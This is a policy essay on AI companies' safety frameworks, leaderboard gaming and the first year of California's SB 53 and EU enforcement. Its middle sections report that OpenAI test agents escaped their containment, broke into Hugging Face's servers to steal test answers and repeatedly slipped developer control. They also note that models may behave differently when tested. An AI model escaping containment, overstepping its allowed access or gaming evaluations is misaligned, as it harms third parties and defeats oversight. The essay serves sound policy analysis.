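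Eleven days after the first announcement, OpenAI said that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical level, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Rewriting a rule just as it starts to constrain a company is one of the forms of gaming described earlier. In OpenAI's favour, it had said in the 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level. But it had not finished the rewrite when it began to suspect that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's executives also make the final decision on whether safeguards are adequate, and can reject the advice of its internal safety group.

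### When is a revision gaming?

A framework that never changed would soon be useless, because models and tests change quickly. The timing of a change and what replaced the old rule can suggest whether the company was learning or gaming the rules. Four of Anthropic's revisions show how hard this can be to judge.

| Change | Anthropic's reason | Sign of learning | Sign of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
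| October 2024: full tests every six months instead of every three | Frequent deadlines led to rushed tests | It disclosed that it had missed a deadline by three days | It relaxed a rule that it had just broken |
| March 2025: no promise to design tests for the next safety level in advance | Dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels | It promised to review every threshold whenever it upgraded safeguards | It removed a deadline shortly before moving up a level |
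| May 2025: security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and misuse by customers was the larger risk | It explained the reasoning publicly | It narrowed the standard in the month it first applied it |
| February 2026: no pledge to pause alone | Careless rivals would continue | It announced the change openly and added risk reports | It removed an expensive promise as models neared the thresholds |

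The October 2024 change looks mostly like learning from experience. A three-day delay is trivial, and Anthropic reported it along with less flattering lapses, such as leaving out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The May 2025 change is more suspicious. Its reasoning is plausible, but Anthropic concluded that it did not need to guard against these insiders just before the requirement to do so was due to take effect, and it did not replace that requirement with another.

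The 2026 rewrite is harder to judge. Two weeks before it, Anthropic had written that its newest model did not reach the threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult". The timing is therefore consistent with Anthropic wanting to avoid a pause. But it had a less conspicuous way to avoid a pause, because it had left its highest safety levels largely undefined. Anthropic acknowledged that it could have defined them to make compliance easy, but rejected this because it would "undermine the intended spirit" of the policy.

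The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that openly breaking a commitment is more honest than silently breaking it later. That is true, and a company that publicly cancels a promise is not strictly gaming it. But anyone who relied on the promise is no better off. A pledge to pause matters most when the company has a lot to lose by pausing, and Anthropic dropped its pledge before that point.

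Making a promise conditional on what rivals do can be reasonable. In the racing model by Han and colleagues, mutual promises to be safe worked well when cheats faced a large enough penalty. Anthropic's version has no penalty, and the company decides whether the evidence about its rivals is strong enough. The company seems to recognise the problem, because its new policy says that third-party governance of all the relevant developers is probably the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations.

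### Twenty-seven tries at a public test

AI developers have also gamed Chatbot Arena, a voluntary test that carried no legal consequences. On this public website, a user types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site ranks models by these votes, and journalists and customers follow the ranking.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It found that the site let a few large developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions in a single month before it released its Llama 4 models.

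Picking the best of many scores raises the result even if every version is equally good. If 27 identical versions had a true score of 1,300, and luck varied each measured score with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best would score about 1,320 on average. Developers could also train on data from the site. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of such data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent increased its win rate on a related test from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights had together received less than a third.

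Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study because they thought the site was treating their model unfairly. They disclosed this, and also that Cohere had submitted private versions as part of the research.

The site's operators disputed the findings, replying that their policy on testing unreleased models was public and that a developer was not treated unfairly just because another chose to submit more models. In December 2024, after Cohere raised the issue, they had promised to show models to users at consistent rates, but the researchers still found large differences afterwards. In April 2025 the operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised to appeal to voters, and that they would update their policies.

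Chatbot Arena measures popularity rather than safety, so this is only indirect evidence about safety tests. It does show that commercial rewards are enough to make developers optimise for a score. Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every result and limiting how many private versions a developer can test at once, perhaps to three. Bolton and colleagues also proposed publishing every result, to stop companies from shopping for credit ratings. A regulator could require the same for safety tests, though scores might still mislead because models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

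### Practices that the laws later copied

The voluntary period also produced many of the practices that governments now require. Anthropic says its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within months, and helped inform California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice. Anthropic has an interest in claiming this influence, but OpenAI's documents give the claim some support by acknowledging that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. OpenAI also acknowledged that Meta's framework had informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track.

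These early frameworks made legislation easier. Lawmakers could require companies to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and describe their safeguards because several companies had already shown they could. The companies also said they intended to follow the White House commitments only until regulation covered the same issues.

Some pledges changed products as well as documents. Anthropic reports that its policy led it to develop filters for dangerous chemical and biological content, because the policy required such protections before the company released more capable models. The full set of safeguards took effect in May 2025, before any of the American state laws applied. Anthropic might have built the filters anyway, but the public condition for release probably made it harder for managers to postpone the work.

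State laws kept weaknesses of the voluntary period along with its useful practices. Each developer can still choose its own thresholds and rewrite its framework. The largest developers have also begun to write separate documents for legal purposes. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework, and OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit the new laws (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI still describes its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and says it includes practices beyond what the law requires. A company with two documents could put its more ambitious promises in the one that is harder for a regulator to enforce.

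## The first year of binding safety rules for AI companies

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and within six weeks a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework. By mid-November, California had sued OpenAI under older laws, and the European Commission had gained the power to fine frontier developers. Courts and regulators have decided very little so far, so the record is mostly allegations and replies.

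### A disputed sentence in OpenAI's framework

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, made the first accusation, which concerned OpenAI's programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the model was the company's first to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework required extra safeguards to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards.

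OpenAI replied that it had not needed the safeguards. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex. It read the framework as requiring the safeguards only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI said its tests and its internal safety group had found no such ability in the model.

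Critics disputed the reading and the finding. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks without human help. OpenAI had acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

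OpenAI first published its reading of the ambiguous wording in launch week, when the stricter reading would have meant either delaying the model or breaking the rule. It could easily have amended the framework beforehand. Ambiguous wording is not evidence of bad faith, and long documents written by several people often contain some. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. OpenAI's reading also made the safeguards depend on an ability that the company could not measure directly and that its own staff assessed.

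A court could settle what the sentence meant, but only if the state sued. OpenAI's sincerity might not protect it, because SB 53's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith covers what a company says, not its separate duty to follow its framework. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny any investigation. No official has announced a finding on the claim.

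### Two frameworks and the missing risk tiers

In May OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to comply with the new laws. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, says OpenAI promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Each tier commits the company to particular safeguards.

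In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times. The company had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The safety reports for these models mentioned no tiers and had no sections matching the four categories. OpenAI had instead published assessments under its older Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI again said it was "confident" in its compliance. It said the newer document explained how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements".

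If the allegation is right, this looks a lot like paper compliance. OpenAI produced the document that the law required, then released three models without visibly using it. But the company had done safety assessments. Under the Preparedness Framework, it had rated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity and slowed the model's development, at some disadvantage to itself. So for cyberattacks and weapons, the missing tiers could be mainly a failure to translate results from one scale to another.

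This defence is weaker for loss of control. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework does not include an assessment of that risk, so OpenAI would have had no result to translate. The same may be true of harmful manipulation, because OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025. For up to two of the four categories, OpenAI's legal document may have committed it to an assessment that its working document didn't include.

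OpenAI might have assigned the tiers privately, which would satisfy the framework unless it promised to publish them. SB 53 separately requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. An inspector could resolve much of this by asking for the internal tier records dated before each release, but SB 53 provides for no routine inspections, so the state would have to open an investigation to find out.

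The possible fines are small for a company of OpenAI's size. The maximum would be $3 million if each model counted as one violation, or $12 million if each missing category counted separately. The Midas Project could make its accusation only because OpenAI had made a specific promise, so a vaguer framework would have protected the company.

Both disputes began when outsiders compared documents that OpenAI had published. This is a benefit of mandatory disclosure, since a small group with no access to the company could find a possible breach by reading. The same method would not work for promises about internal security or staff training, because the evidence stays inside the company.

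### The Hugging Face intrusion

The most serious known incident of the year tested a different part of SB 53, the duty to report. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well experimental models could hack. It ran them as agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little human help, in an environment that was supposed to contain them. Agents escaped to the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. KQED explained that OpenAI had told the models to hack but had not told them to break into another company's servers.

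The agents were in effect trying to steal the answers to the test. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026, Mission Local) reports that about 700 of them took part. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to OpenAI's own testing. OpenAI then disclosed the incident and wrote that it needed stronger protections during evaluations and better monitoring of internal tests.

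SB 53 apparently did not require OpenAI to tell the state about the hack. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. LawAI, a legal research institute, concluded that three of the act's four kinds of critical safety incident did not apply. It thought the hack might meet parts of the fourth, which covers models that deceive their developers, but doubted that it qualified.

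New York and Illinois would probably not have required a report either. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, judged in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* that the incident fell below the thresholds in all three states, and that these laws require little more than a summary even when an incident qualifies. Policymakers' knowledge of the intrusion therefore depended on what OpenAI and outside investigators chose to publish.

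A high threshold has some justification. Developers run a great many tests, and an office that received a report each time an agent misbehaved would struggle to spot the serious cases. But a rule could exclude trivial misbehaviour and still cover agents that break into another organisation's computers.

In 2024, California Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill by State Senator Scott Wiener with a broader reporting rule. It would have required reports within 72 hours of incidents that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, including a model acting autonomously in a way no user had requested. This wording fits the Hugging Face case much better, although OpenAI could still have argued about how much the risk had risen. Wiener, who also wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that settling for the narrower law had been a mistake.

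Even a broad reporting duty depends on the company noticing the incident. SB 53's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, and OpenAI says it learned of the intrusion from Hugging Face. If the victim had been a small organisation with no security staff, perhaps nobody would have known. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has testified to Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them.

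### California's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta's office opened a formal investigation of the incident in September. At the end of the month, it served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Duball noted reports that the Federal Trade Commission was also stepping up an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers (*OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

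California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computing resources. It also describes similar intrusions into other systems, including foreign government databases holding health information and OpenAI's own critical systems. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

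OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's announcement, so this reply has some merit as a complaint about fairness, but it doesn't answer the allegation that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate.

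| What the state alleges | OpenAI's public reply | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Every major AI laboratory has identified the same challenge | Internal records of what staff knew before the tests |
| It misled customers and the public about its precautions | It takes such misbehaviour by models seriously | Its published assurances, compared with its monitoring records |
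| It obstructed the investigation with redacted documents and public material | It has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office | What the subpoenas demanded, compared with what OpenAI produced |

No court has ruled on any of these points. The complaint is the state's account, and its lawyers wrote it to persuade. The figure of 80 is also hard to interpret without a definition of "loss of control", which could mean anything from an agent opening a forbidden file to an attack on another company.

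### Why the state used older laws

The complaint's caption cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, which dates from 1872. It does not cite SB 53, although that law was written for companies like OpenAI.

SB 53 could still play a part in the case. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a practice can be "unlawful" because it violates another statute. California could therefore argue that OpenAI engaged in unfair competition by violating SB 53. The complaint's allegation that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" would fit that argument, but those policies might not be part of the framework that SB 53 makes binding.

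The older laws have advantages for the state. The enforcement clause in SB 53 provides only for a fine, but under public nuisance law a court can order whoever interferes with the health, safety or property of a whole community to remove the danger. California cities and counties used public nuisance law against former makers of lead paint, who agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million towards removing the paint from homes. A similar order against OpenAI could require better containment and monitoring of its tests.

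The penalties could also be larger than SB 53's $1 million. The Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 for each violation, so if a court found that OpenAI had misled a million customers and counted each customer as a violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. A judge could count violations differently or impose far less.

An unfair competition claim also lets the state avoid SB 53's narrow definitions. The state can argue that OpenAI misleadingly assured customers that it tested its models under strict control. To win, it does not have to show a catastrophic risk or prove that an incident met the reporting threshold.

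The state's choice of laws suggests that SB 53 was not its best tool for the kind of event many people expected the new law to address. The choice does not show that OpenAI complied with SB 53, because prosecutors often pick the claim that is easiest to prove, and the state says it is still missing much of the evidence.

The suit also matters for voluntary standards. If the state wins on its claim about misleading assurances, a company could face legal consequences for a safety promise that no statute requires, provided it used the promise to reassure customers. This would deter false promises, but cautious lawyers might also advise companies to promise less. SB 53 at least prevents large developers from saying nothing, so the two kinds of law could complement each other.

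### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On 21 August, between the hearing and the formal investigation, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It wanted the act to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents, and strengthen cybersecurity throughout development.

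The proposal addresses the main gaps that the Hugging Face incident exposed. The agents came from models that OpenAI had not released, and the company had not noticed the agents leaving. Nathan Calvin, who had criticised OpenAI in February, welcomed the specific request, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. He wrote that the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers, and that hearing it from OpenAI helps.

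The request was also a change of position. OpenAI had fought SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until after Newsom signed it. In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI (2025) urged California to avoid duplicating the rules of similar democratic governments. It said the EU's code of practice, which it had just announced it would sign, already created similar requirements.

Sceptics suspected commercial motives. The Next Web cites a Business Insider journalist's view that OpenAI could advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. The amendment would also require OpenAI's rivals to improve their monitoring, which could cost a smaller company a great deal. It would cost OpenAI relatively little, because OpenAI had to improve its own monitoring after July anyway.

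The details only partly support this suspicion. Most start-ups fall below SB 53's computing threshold, so the amendment would not affect them. OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, seemed most worried about rivals that develop open models. Many of them are Chinese, they are only months behind, and California would find them hard to regulate. OpenAI also had more publicly known incidents than any competitor, so it would probably have had the most to report.

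The wording of OpenAI's proposed definition is a better reason for caution than OpenAI's motive. OpenAI wanted serious incidents to mean conduct that could bypass an outside party's security controls and "compromise the third party’s confidential information". This would cover the break-in at Hugging Face. It would apparently exclude the case in the state's complaint in which agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own systems, because no third party was involved. It might also exclude agents that used someone else's computers without reading anything confidential. A legislature could adopt OpenAI's idea but write its own definition.

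OpenAI made its request with only days left in California's legislative session. The Next Web noted that OpenAI had not said whether it would monitor models during training if the amendments failed. A company that considers such monitoring essential can do it without a law requiring it.

### Europe's first months of enforcement

The European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a few weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion. Four months is too short to judge how it will use this power. Its first fine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, was €120 million against X in December 2025, two years after it opened proceedings.

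The European rules would probably have handled the Hugging Face case differently. The EU's code of practice asks signatories to send the AI Office an initial report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, even if no one was hurt. It is debatable whether this duty covers an experimental model that a company has not released in Europe. The five days also begin only when the company discovers the breach, so the code, like SB 53, depends on good monitoring.

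Europe may also have influenced the dispute over OpenAI's missing risk tiers. The four categories in the Frontier Governance Framework closely match the four risks named in the European code, so OpenAI seems to have written one document for both Europe and California. One of the four, harmful manipulation, is not among the catastrophic risks that SB 53 defines. Because OpenAI included it in the framework it published for California, the state may also be able to enforce that European commitment.

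The European AI Office can check such a promise earlier than California can. It should already have OpenAI's report on each model, and it can ask for the assessment behind a tier before anybody complains. If OpenAI did assign the tiers privately, the Office may already have them.

But developers write these reports themselves. If the AI Office only read them, European enforcement would depend on the companies' own declarations, which was also the weakness of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. The AI Act also lets the Commission demand access to a model, evaluate it and appoint independent experts to help. The number of models the Commission itself evaluates will therefore be a better early sign of serious enforcement than the number of letters it sends, because a company can answer a letter with well-written paperwork.

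### What one year can show

Under the binding rules, developers published safety frameworks, and some disputes arose about whether OpenAI had followed its own. There is no sign yet of a penalty under SB 53. This tells us little about whether the threat of one works, because developers may have postponed releases or run extra tests for legal reasons without announcing it.

The clearest changes in behaviour came after the July incident. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. No reporting duty or fine forced OpenAI to accept these delays. Embarrassment, fear of further incidents and the prospect of a lawsuit or stricter laws could all have contributed.

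Most of this evidence concerns OpenAI. It may have broken more rules than its competitors, or it may have attracted more scrutiny because it is better known and published more specific promises. Comparing companies would require checking every large developer's model reports against its framework in the same way, as researchers did for the White House commitments.

Researchers also can't compare developers covered by SB 53 with similar ones outside it, because the law began to apply to all the large frontier developers on the same day. They could compare the years before and after it took effect, but the models also changed greatly over that period. An agent in 2026 could do far more damage outside its test environment than one in 2024, so the number of serious incidents could rise even if the law made every developer more careful.

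Incidents also need to be measured as a share of test runs. Eighty losses of control would be a rate of 0.8 per cent in 10,000 runs, but 0.008 per cent in a million. A developer that doubled its testing and improved its monitoring would probably find more incidents even if its models had become safer. To measure a fall in risk, a regulator would need every developer to use the same definition of a lost agent and to report how many tests it had run.

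California collects much less than this. Developers confidentially file incident reports and summaries of internal risks through the Office of Emergency Services' *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. From January 2027, the office must publish an anonymised annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. A summary with no incidents would not show that 2026 was a safe year, because under the office's interpretation the Hugging Face intrusion does not count as a critical safety incident.
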